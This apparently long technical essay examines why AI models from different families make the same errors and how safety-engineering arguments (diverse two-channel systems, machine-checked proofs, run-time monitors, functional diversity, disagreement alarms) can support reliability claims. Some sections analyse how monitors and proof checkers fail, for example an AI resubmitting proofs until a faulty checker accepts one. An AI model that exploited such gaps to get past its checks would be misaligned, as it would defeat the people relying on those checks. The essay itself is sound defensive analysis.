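A vote can only return an answer that some model gave. The *all-wrong rate*, which Chen writes as β, is the share of questions that every model in a set gets wrong. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β.

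In the September update of his web page *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), Chen traced what had looked like strong evidence of an industry-wide blind spot to evaluation errors. In June 2026, he had reported that all 67 models in his study, from 21 providers, missed 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions. Sixteen of the 17 cases were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" that no response could match, and the other was a truncated answer.

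After the audit, no model set missed all of the questions in common on most of the tests, and the exceptions were few:

| Test | Questions that every model missed |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0 of 330 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0 of 54 |
| Mixed professional subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 1 of 124 |

The reviewers also judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question to be ambiguous. For the science questions, Chen's first version reported 10 shared failures out of 79 when the models had to answer without seeing the options. Most of those 10 could not be answered without the options. In both formats, at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that remained, though four would count as shared failures under the strictest grading rule.

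These results are good evidence against large blind spots common to all current models, at least on tests of this kind. They are weaker evidence about very rare failures, because zero cases in 330 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an all-wrong rate of up to about 0.9%. A set of 67 models also has many more chances to produce a right answer than the three a developer might use.

The June paper also argues that pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate, and this argument does not depend on the faulty grading. For example, suppose two sets of three models answer 1,000 questions. If every model misses 100 questions and every pair within a set shares 20 misses, all the pairwise correlations are identical.

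| Questions out of 1,000 | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 760 | 740 |
| Exactly one wrong | 180 | 240 |
| Exactly two wrong | 60 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Majority wrong | 60 | 20 |

In the first set, each pair of models shares misses on a different group of questions, so a perfect method of choosing among the answers would always succeed. In the second set, all three models miss the same 20 questions, so no method of choosing could do better than 98%. A majority vote still works better in the second set, because it is wrong on only 20 questions instead of 60. The all-wrong rate therefore limits the accuracy of any method of choosing, but a lower rate does not guarantee a better vote.

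Researchers can fill this gap only by assuming something about how failures combine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each model a score that is partly common to all the models and partly its own:

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ

Here U is the common part, ξ is the model's own part, and ρ sets how much the models share. A model is wrong when its score crosses a threshold. Unless ρ is 1, the chance that all the models are wrong falls toward zero as more models are added. Chen considers a different possibility, in which every model gets the same 1% of questions wrong, for example. The chance that all the models are wrong could then never fall below 1%, however many models are added.

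The 17 mathematics questions had been his main evidence for this second pattern. They fit it because a faulty answer key marks every model wrong at once. The grading defects must also have affected many other questions, since the best model's score rose from 83.6% in the June paper to 98.8% after the audit.

The same problem may affect other studies of correlated errors. Suppose two models are independently wrong on 5% of questions, and a faulty answer key marks both of them wrong on another 5%. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.49, higher than Kohli's average. In a multiple-choice test, a faulty key can make two models appear to share a wrong answer when both chose the right one. Manrique and colleagues reviewed the five legal questions that all 15 models missed. One needed a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested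 doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer. Researchers should probably read every question that all their models miss before treating those misses as evidence of a shared weakness.

Because there are so few questions that all the models get wrong, the main difficulty is knowing which model to trust. Chen tried four ways of predicting this for each question and found no reliable gain. In one, GPT-5-mini was given a description of each model's strengths and chose the best overall model for every question.

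### Why different families fail together

Spiro suggests that models make similar errors because they share training data, tuning methods and a basic architecture, but it does not separate these causes. Few studies do, because companies change many things at once and publish little about the changes. The evidence is therefore stronger for some causes than for others.

Companies that train their models on the same web pages can give them the same mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of text often contain many factual errors and that base models may repeat them. Later tuning removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

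*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The models assigned certain features too often or too rarely, and their biases were almost the same in direction and size. The paper attributes this to the web text the models share and describes them as different in essentially every other respect. That description overstates the difference, since their developers may also use similar tuning methods or learn from one another's models. Still, shared text is a plausible explanation for shared misconceptions about obscure facts. Switching to another family removes this cause only to the extent that the new family learned from different text, which nobody outside the companies can easily check.

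Developers often fine-tune an existing base model instead of training one from scratch. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses the same mathematics that Eckhardt and Lee used for programs to show why models with a shared base tend to fail together. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of having a gap on some topic and, if it does, each model fine-tuned from it fails with probability 0.9. Three models with separate base models all fail with probability 0.09³, or about 0.07%. If they share a base model, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.3%, which is 100 times higher.

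Switching to a model from a truly different family removes this cause completely, but switching companies may not. The legal test included Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. A table of vendors lists them as separate, although the second is named after the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats vendor labels as weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model is updated.

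**Learning from other models' outputs.** In *distillation*, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained students on the outputs of three teachers and tested how they performed when reasoning from another source was inserted into their own. The students inherited their teachers' weaknesses even when the training answers contained no errors, so filtering out wrong answers is not enough to prevent this.

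This experiment is the most direct evidence for any of the causes because it varied the teacher under controlled conditions. However, it covered one kind of weakness and does not show how much of the correlation between major commercial models comes from distillation. Using a different family helps only if the two families did not learn from the same teacher.

**Similar tuning.** After a base model is trained on large amounts of text, developers tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models before and after this tuning on 22,267 factual questions. In all five families tested, tuning multiplied the number of high-confidence errors by 10 to 35. One Qwen model made 2,061 such errors after tuning, on about 9% of the questions. The families developed the same kind of problem, but this doesn't prove that they gave the same wrong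 answers to the same questions.

Tuning can also make a single model's answers more alike. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from an untuned Qwen model fell into about 9.3 groups on average, compared with 3.6 for a tuned one. The effect was much weaker in the other two families tested, where tuned models' answers still fell into more than seven groups. Such similarity mainly reduces the benefit of running one model repeatedly. For different models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that instruction tuning strengthens the tendency of more capable models to make similar mistakes.

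The convergence may start early in tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared answers to open-ended questions after each of three tuning stages and found that they were already very similar after the first, in which models learn from example instructions and answers. Skipping the later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, would therefore not be enough to restore variety. Models from different families are tuned differently in detail but probably with the same general approach, so choosing another family only partly removes this cause of similar answers.

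**Shared prompts and documents.** A misleading instruction can affect every model that receives it. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and changed the temperature, and the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.9. The correlation therefore did not depend on one particular wording. But all nine models received the same new instructions each time, so the experiment does not show what would happen if each model received different instructions.

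Documents can link models in the same way. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) examined product recommendations by OpenAI and Anthropic models that retrieve information before they answer. The two companies' models often chose different brands, but when both left out a brand, the reason was of the same type 95.1% of the time. Most often, neither had found the brand, and a vote cannot recover a brand that no model retrieved. However, the types would match 95.1% of the time by chance if 97.5% of each company's failures were of this one type.

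Models from different families can still fail together if they share a faulty prompt or document. In the chemical hazard system, all three models read images of the same page. If the first agent had found the page for the wrong substance, all three could have read it correctly and agreed on the wrong hazards. Having a second agent find the page in a different way would protect against that mistake, even if all the agents used the same model.

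## Reliability arguments that do not need independent failures

Engineers cannot assume that channels fail independently, so they need a way to justify reliability claims other than multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. The alternatives rest on their own assumptions, which are easier to defend for some systems than for others.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK has two systems, each of which can shut down the reactor by itself. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no design faults. The secondary system does much less and does not depend on software.

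In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed a way to assess pairs like this one. Engineers estimate how often the complex channel, A, fails and the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that B would fail on at least one possible input. A perfect channel may have minor flaws, but none that could cause the critical failure the system is meant to prevent.

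Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random input and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

- The system fails only if both channels fail on the same input.
- B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system fails no more often than A fails while B is imperfect.
- Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which input arrives. Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make A more likely to fail on the current input, so engineers can multiply the two probabilities.

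P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The covariance term in Littlewood and Miller's model does not arise here, because B's being imperfect, unlike a failure of B, does not suggest that the current input is difficult. However, the calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Suppose A fails on one input in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The system then fails on at most one input in 100,000, averaged over all the B channels that the same development process might have produced. Any one system has a 99% chance of never failing, because B is perfect, and a 1% chance of failing on up to one input in 1,000.

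An AI model could serve as channel A, because the argument uses only its overall failure rate, regardless of whether the failures come from unlucky random draws or from gaps in what the model has learned. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support values of pA down to about one in 10,000, provided the tests match real use and the testers can recognize a wrong answer. An AI model would be a poor choice for channel B, since nobody can plausibly claim it will never make a critical mistake.

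The estimate of pB is harder to justify than that of pA. Engineers cannot obtain it by counting B's failures, because a single failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for a thoroughly verified channel, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The task must also be simple enough for a channel like B to exist, which is true of shutting down a reactor but not of answering legal questions.

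### When the probabilities are uncertain

The derivation treats pA and pB as known numbers, but assessors can only estimate them. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, the assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make a fault in B more likely too, so their doubts about the two channels are related.

| Developers' understanding | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|
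| Good | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 |
| Bad | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0000324 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000164 |

Multiplying the average values of pA and pB gives 0.00001, but the correct average of the products is 64% higher.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by putting all the shared doubts into one number, C, the probability of a problem that affects both channels. They assume that the system always fails if there is such a problem:

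P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

In their example, C is one in 100,000, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, which gives a failure probability of about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would only halve the failure probability, because C alone contributes one in 100,000. UK guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends claiming a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults. This limit is based on judgment rather than measurement, and it determines most of the result.

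Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) offer a method that does not need C, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million inputs. This holds however closely the two doubts are related, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed 5% plus 10%. But the remaining 15% can largely determine the average failure probability, which would be about one in 6,700 if the system failed once in 1,000 inputs in those cases.

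### A limit on the most difficult input

Two ordinary versions also allow a calculation without failure independence, provided someone can say how difficult the most difficult input is. If θmax is the highest value of the difficulty function, then θ(x)² is never more than θmax × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) ≤ θmax × P(one fails)

If at most 10% of the versions that teams might write fail on any given input, a second version reduces failures at least tenfold on average. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) points out that the share of versions failing on any one input cannot exceed the share that contain a fault. If one version in 20 is faulty, the improvement is therefore at least 20-fold. As in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, the chance of a fault takes the place of a second failure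 probability.

Like the models it builds on, this argument assumes separate development and describes only an average pair. The guarantee can also be weak. In a collection of about 3,000 early programs for a simple problem, 23% failed on the most difficult input, so the guaranteed improvement was only about fourfold. The wrong circle appeared in 18 of the 48 AI-written Launch Interceptor programs, which would reduce the guaranteed improvement to less than threefold.

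The largest problem is finding θmax. Bishop and Strigini saw no credible way to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application. They suggested using the amount of logic that handles each kind of input as a rough guide. Across 96 industrial control programs, they found that the number of faults rose roughly in proportion to program size. But developers may check the complicated parts more carefully, so the relationship may not hold within a single program.

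### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof that a program behaves correctly on every input would be the best evidence that it is perfect. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that covered 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs with Theorem, a software verification company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

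The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified every step. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

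Fuzz tests can try only some of these inputs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof covers such a case if the case falls within the proof's stated limits. It also avoids the problem Butler and Finelli described, because it does not depend on waiting for rare failures.

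A proof of this kind can therefore greatly reduce the probability that a channel will crash, but it does not show that the channel gives the right answers. A reactor protection program that always reported that no shutdown was necessary would pass a no-crash proof. To support a claim of perfection, engineers would have to prove that the program requests a shutdown whenever the reactor needs one.

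Claude's proofs can be useful even if Claude is unreliable, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. This resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pair, with a complex AI model as channel A and a small checker as channel B. But a model can keep submitting proofs until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, the model will almost certainly submit at least one false proof, so the protection depends entirely on the probability that the checker is sound.

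For this reason, developers also use redundancy in the checkers. Lean, another proof checker, has versions of its core in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these versions allow cross-checking, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This was also the original argument for N-version programming, so the results with human programmers are a reason to be cautious about it. Still, requiring every checker to accept a proof cannot make it easier for a false proof to pass.

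### Errors that a proof leaves

A proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the proof as evidence for a lower pB, not as a guarantee that the program is perfect, and they use C to allow for requirements mistakes that both channels share.

The KFK experiment with reactor shutdown programs gives a rough idea of how many faults could remain after proving that all the programs follow their specification. Ten of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing came from the specification itself, so such a proof would have removed at most eight.

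The assumptions in a proof can also be wrong. Engineers could have proved that Ariane 5's conversion of horizontal bias would never overflow if they had assumed the range of velocities seen on Ariane 4. That proof would have been valid, but the rocket would still have failed. Attempting the proof with Ariane 5's actual velocities would have exposed the problem, so the outcome depended on someone checking whether the old range still applied.

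Another Anthropic study suggests that finding the right rule to check is often harder than checking it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule about how the program was meant to behave. Claude Mythos 5 tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct. It rediscovered all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the broken rules, but only eight when it had to work out the rules from the source code. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the correct rule also indicated where to look.

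Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the results above support it.

Proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the computer. Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux. Because they cover the compiled program, they do not depend on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how the security firm Zellic took the same approach for the more common x86 processors. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers this a real improvement but notes that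 people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

The parts of a system that a proof does not cover can contain ordinary mistakes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz-testing a verified version of the compression program zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime. In a safety channel, the operating system, sensors and wiring need the same scrutiny.

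### A monitor that can take over

Many systems have no simple channel that can do the whole job, but a simple program may still detect danger. In *run-time assurance*, a conventionally verified monitor watches a component that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network. If the component is about to take the system outside the region that engineers have shown to be safe, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup.

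Suppose a neural network controls an aircraft's descent, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. The aircraft must not go below 300 meters on this part of its route. It is descending at 20 meters per second, and the backup can reduce that speed by 4 meters per second every second, so leveling off takes five seconds and 50 meters. The monitor must therefore hand over control by 350 meters, or by 370 meters if the handover takes a second. Engineers can verify this calculation without knowing why the network made its choices.

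Littlewood and Rushby analyze a closely related design, in which the monitor raises an alarm and another system responds. If F is the rate at which the main channel breaks a safety limit, p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of undetected failures caused by parts that both channels share, then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × p

If the main channel breaks a limit once in 10,000 hours (F) and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect (p), F × p is one failure in ten million hours. If shared sensors also caused an undetected failure once in ten million hours, the total rate would double. When aviation guidance allows one program at level A and the other at level C, the monitor can be the level A program.

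The formula holds only if the limits describe the real danger. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their supply tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault kept the active fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this rule was meant to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

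A monitor can also do harm when it works exactly as specified. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled so fast that the readings exceeded what a monitor was programmed to accept as physically possible. The monitor treated them as a sign of a failed data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The readings were correct. Proving that the monitor's program met its specification would not have prevented the reset, because the mistake was in the specification.

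Some errors break no limit that a simple monitor can check. If the network in the earlier example mistook a taxiway for the runway, it could fly a smooth approach at a safe speed and height. The monitor would detect the mistake only if it also checked the aircraft's position against a map of the airport. Run-time assurance is therefore most convincing for dangers that engineers can define with a few measurements, such as flying too low, and much less convincing for mistakes about what a camera image shows.

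The backup must also be able to recover from any state in which it takes over. The more often the AI component approaches the boundary, the more often the system depends on that recovery, so poor performance by the AI still reduces safety even with a good monitor.

### Channels that measure different things

Giving the channels different information can also reduce shared failures. In *functional diversity*, the channels use different sensors or physical quantities as well as different programs. One channel of a reactor protection system might act on temperature and the other on pressure. A faulty thermometer then affects only one channel, and the two development teams have to solve different problems.

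Littlewood and colleagues consider functional diversity, in which channels rely on different measurements such as temperature and pressure, an effective way to improve reliability, but not enough to justify assuming that the channels fail independently. A situation that is difficult to recognize from temperature may also be difficult to recognize from pressure, so they expect the channels' failures to be positively correlated in general.

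Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driving systems, has applied the idea to self-driving cars. It developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). The company has argued that testing each system separately requires far less driving than testing the combination to the same standard. This reduction in driving depends on the two systems failing nearly independently.

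The sensors have different weaknesses: low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and radar cannot read a traffic light as a camera can. But heavy rain or snow can interfere with both cameras and lidar. Suppose each perception system makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 10,000. If the mistakes were independent, both systems would make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of driving takes place in very bad weather, and that half of each system's mistakes occur then. Each system then fails in one of every 200 bad-weather hours. Even if the systems fail independently within each kind of weather, both fail in the same hour about once in four million hours, which is about 25 times as often as if their mistakes were independent overall.

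These figures are only illustrative, but they show why developers would need to test both systems together in difficult conditions. The two systems could also share a map, a definition of what counts as an obstacle, or the software that decides how to drive. An unusual vehicle missing from both teams' training data could confuse both systems, even if the sensors worked perfectly. Functional diversity is probably still more useful than a second program for the same camera, because it removes some common causes of failure.

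When radar and cameras disagree, a car has to decide which to trust. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, cited this problem in 2021 when he argued that it is better to concentrate on cameras. Relying on cameras alone avoids the disagreement, but it does not prevent the cameras' mistakes, and it removes one way of noticing them.

A car that brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle doesn't have to choose between them when they disagree, but it also acts on both systems' false alarms. If each system falsely detects an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the car will brake unnecessarily almost twice in 1,000 hours. On a busy road, unnecessary braking could cause the kind of accident the second system was meant to prevent.

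### Disagreement as an alarm

When channels disagree and there is time, a system can stop or ask a person. This assumes that stopping is safe, that the person can judge the case better than the channels can, and that the channels rarely make the same mistake. The last assumption is the weakest for AI models.

Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions and each gets 5% wrong. Both are wrong on 2% of the questions, and in 60% of those cases they give the same wrong answer. The 60% figure is the average agreement that Kim and colleagues found on one of their leaderboards.

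| Result | Questions | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,200 | No |
| One right, one wrong | 600 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 80 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 120 | No |

A person would have to review 680 questions. If the reviewer always found the right answer, this modest amount of work would cut the number of errors from 500 with one model to 120. If the reviewer got one in ten of these questions wrong, there would be 188 errors. People may do worse than that on the cases that confuse AI models, particularly if they have little time or tend to trust a confident explanation.

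Some alarms will be false, as on the A330 that landed in Taipei, and the number of alarms does not show how many shared errors remain. If developers update both models and the alarms fall by half, the models may have become more accurate or only more alike. In the second case, the system could produce more undetected errors while appearing to improve.

To distinguish these cases, someone has to check a random sample of the questions on which the models agree. In the example, about 1.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. A careful reviewer who checked 300 of them would find about four errors on average and would have about a 2% chance of finding none. A reviewer who found none could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agreed answers were wrong. The check works only if the reviewer finds each answer without seeing the models' answer, and it cannot establish the extremely low error rates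 that aircraft need.
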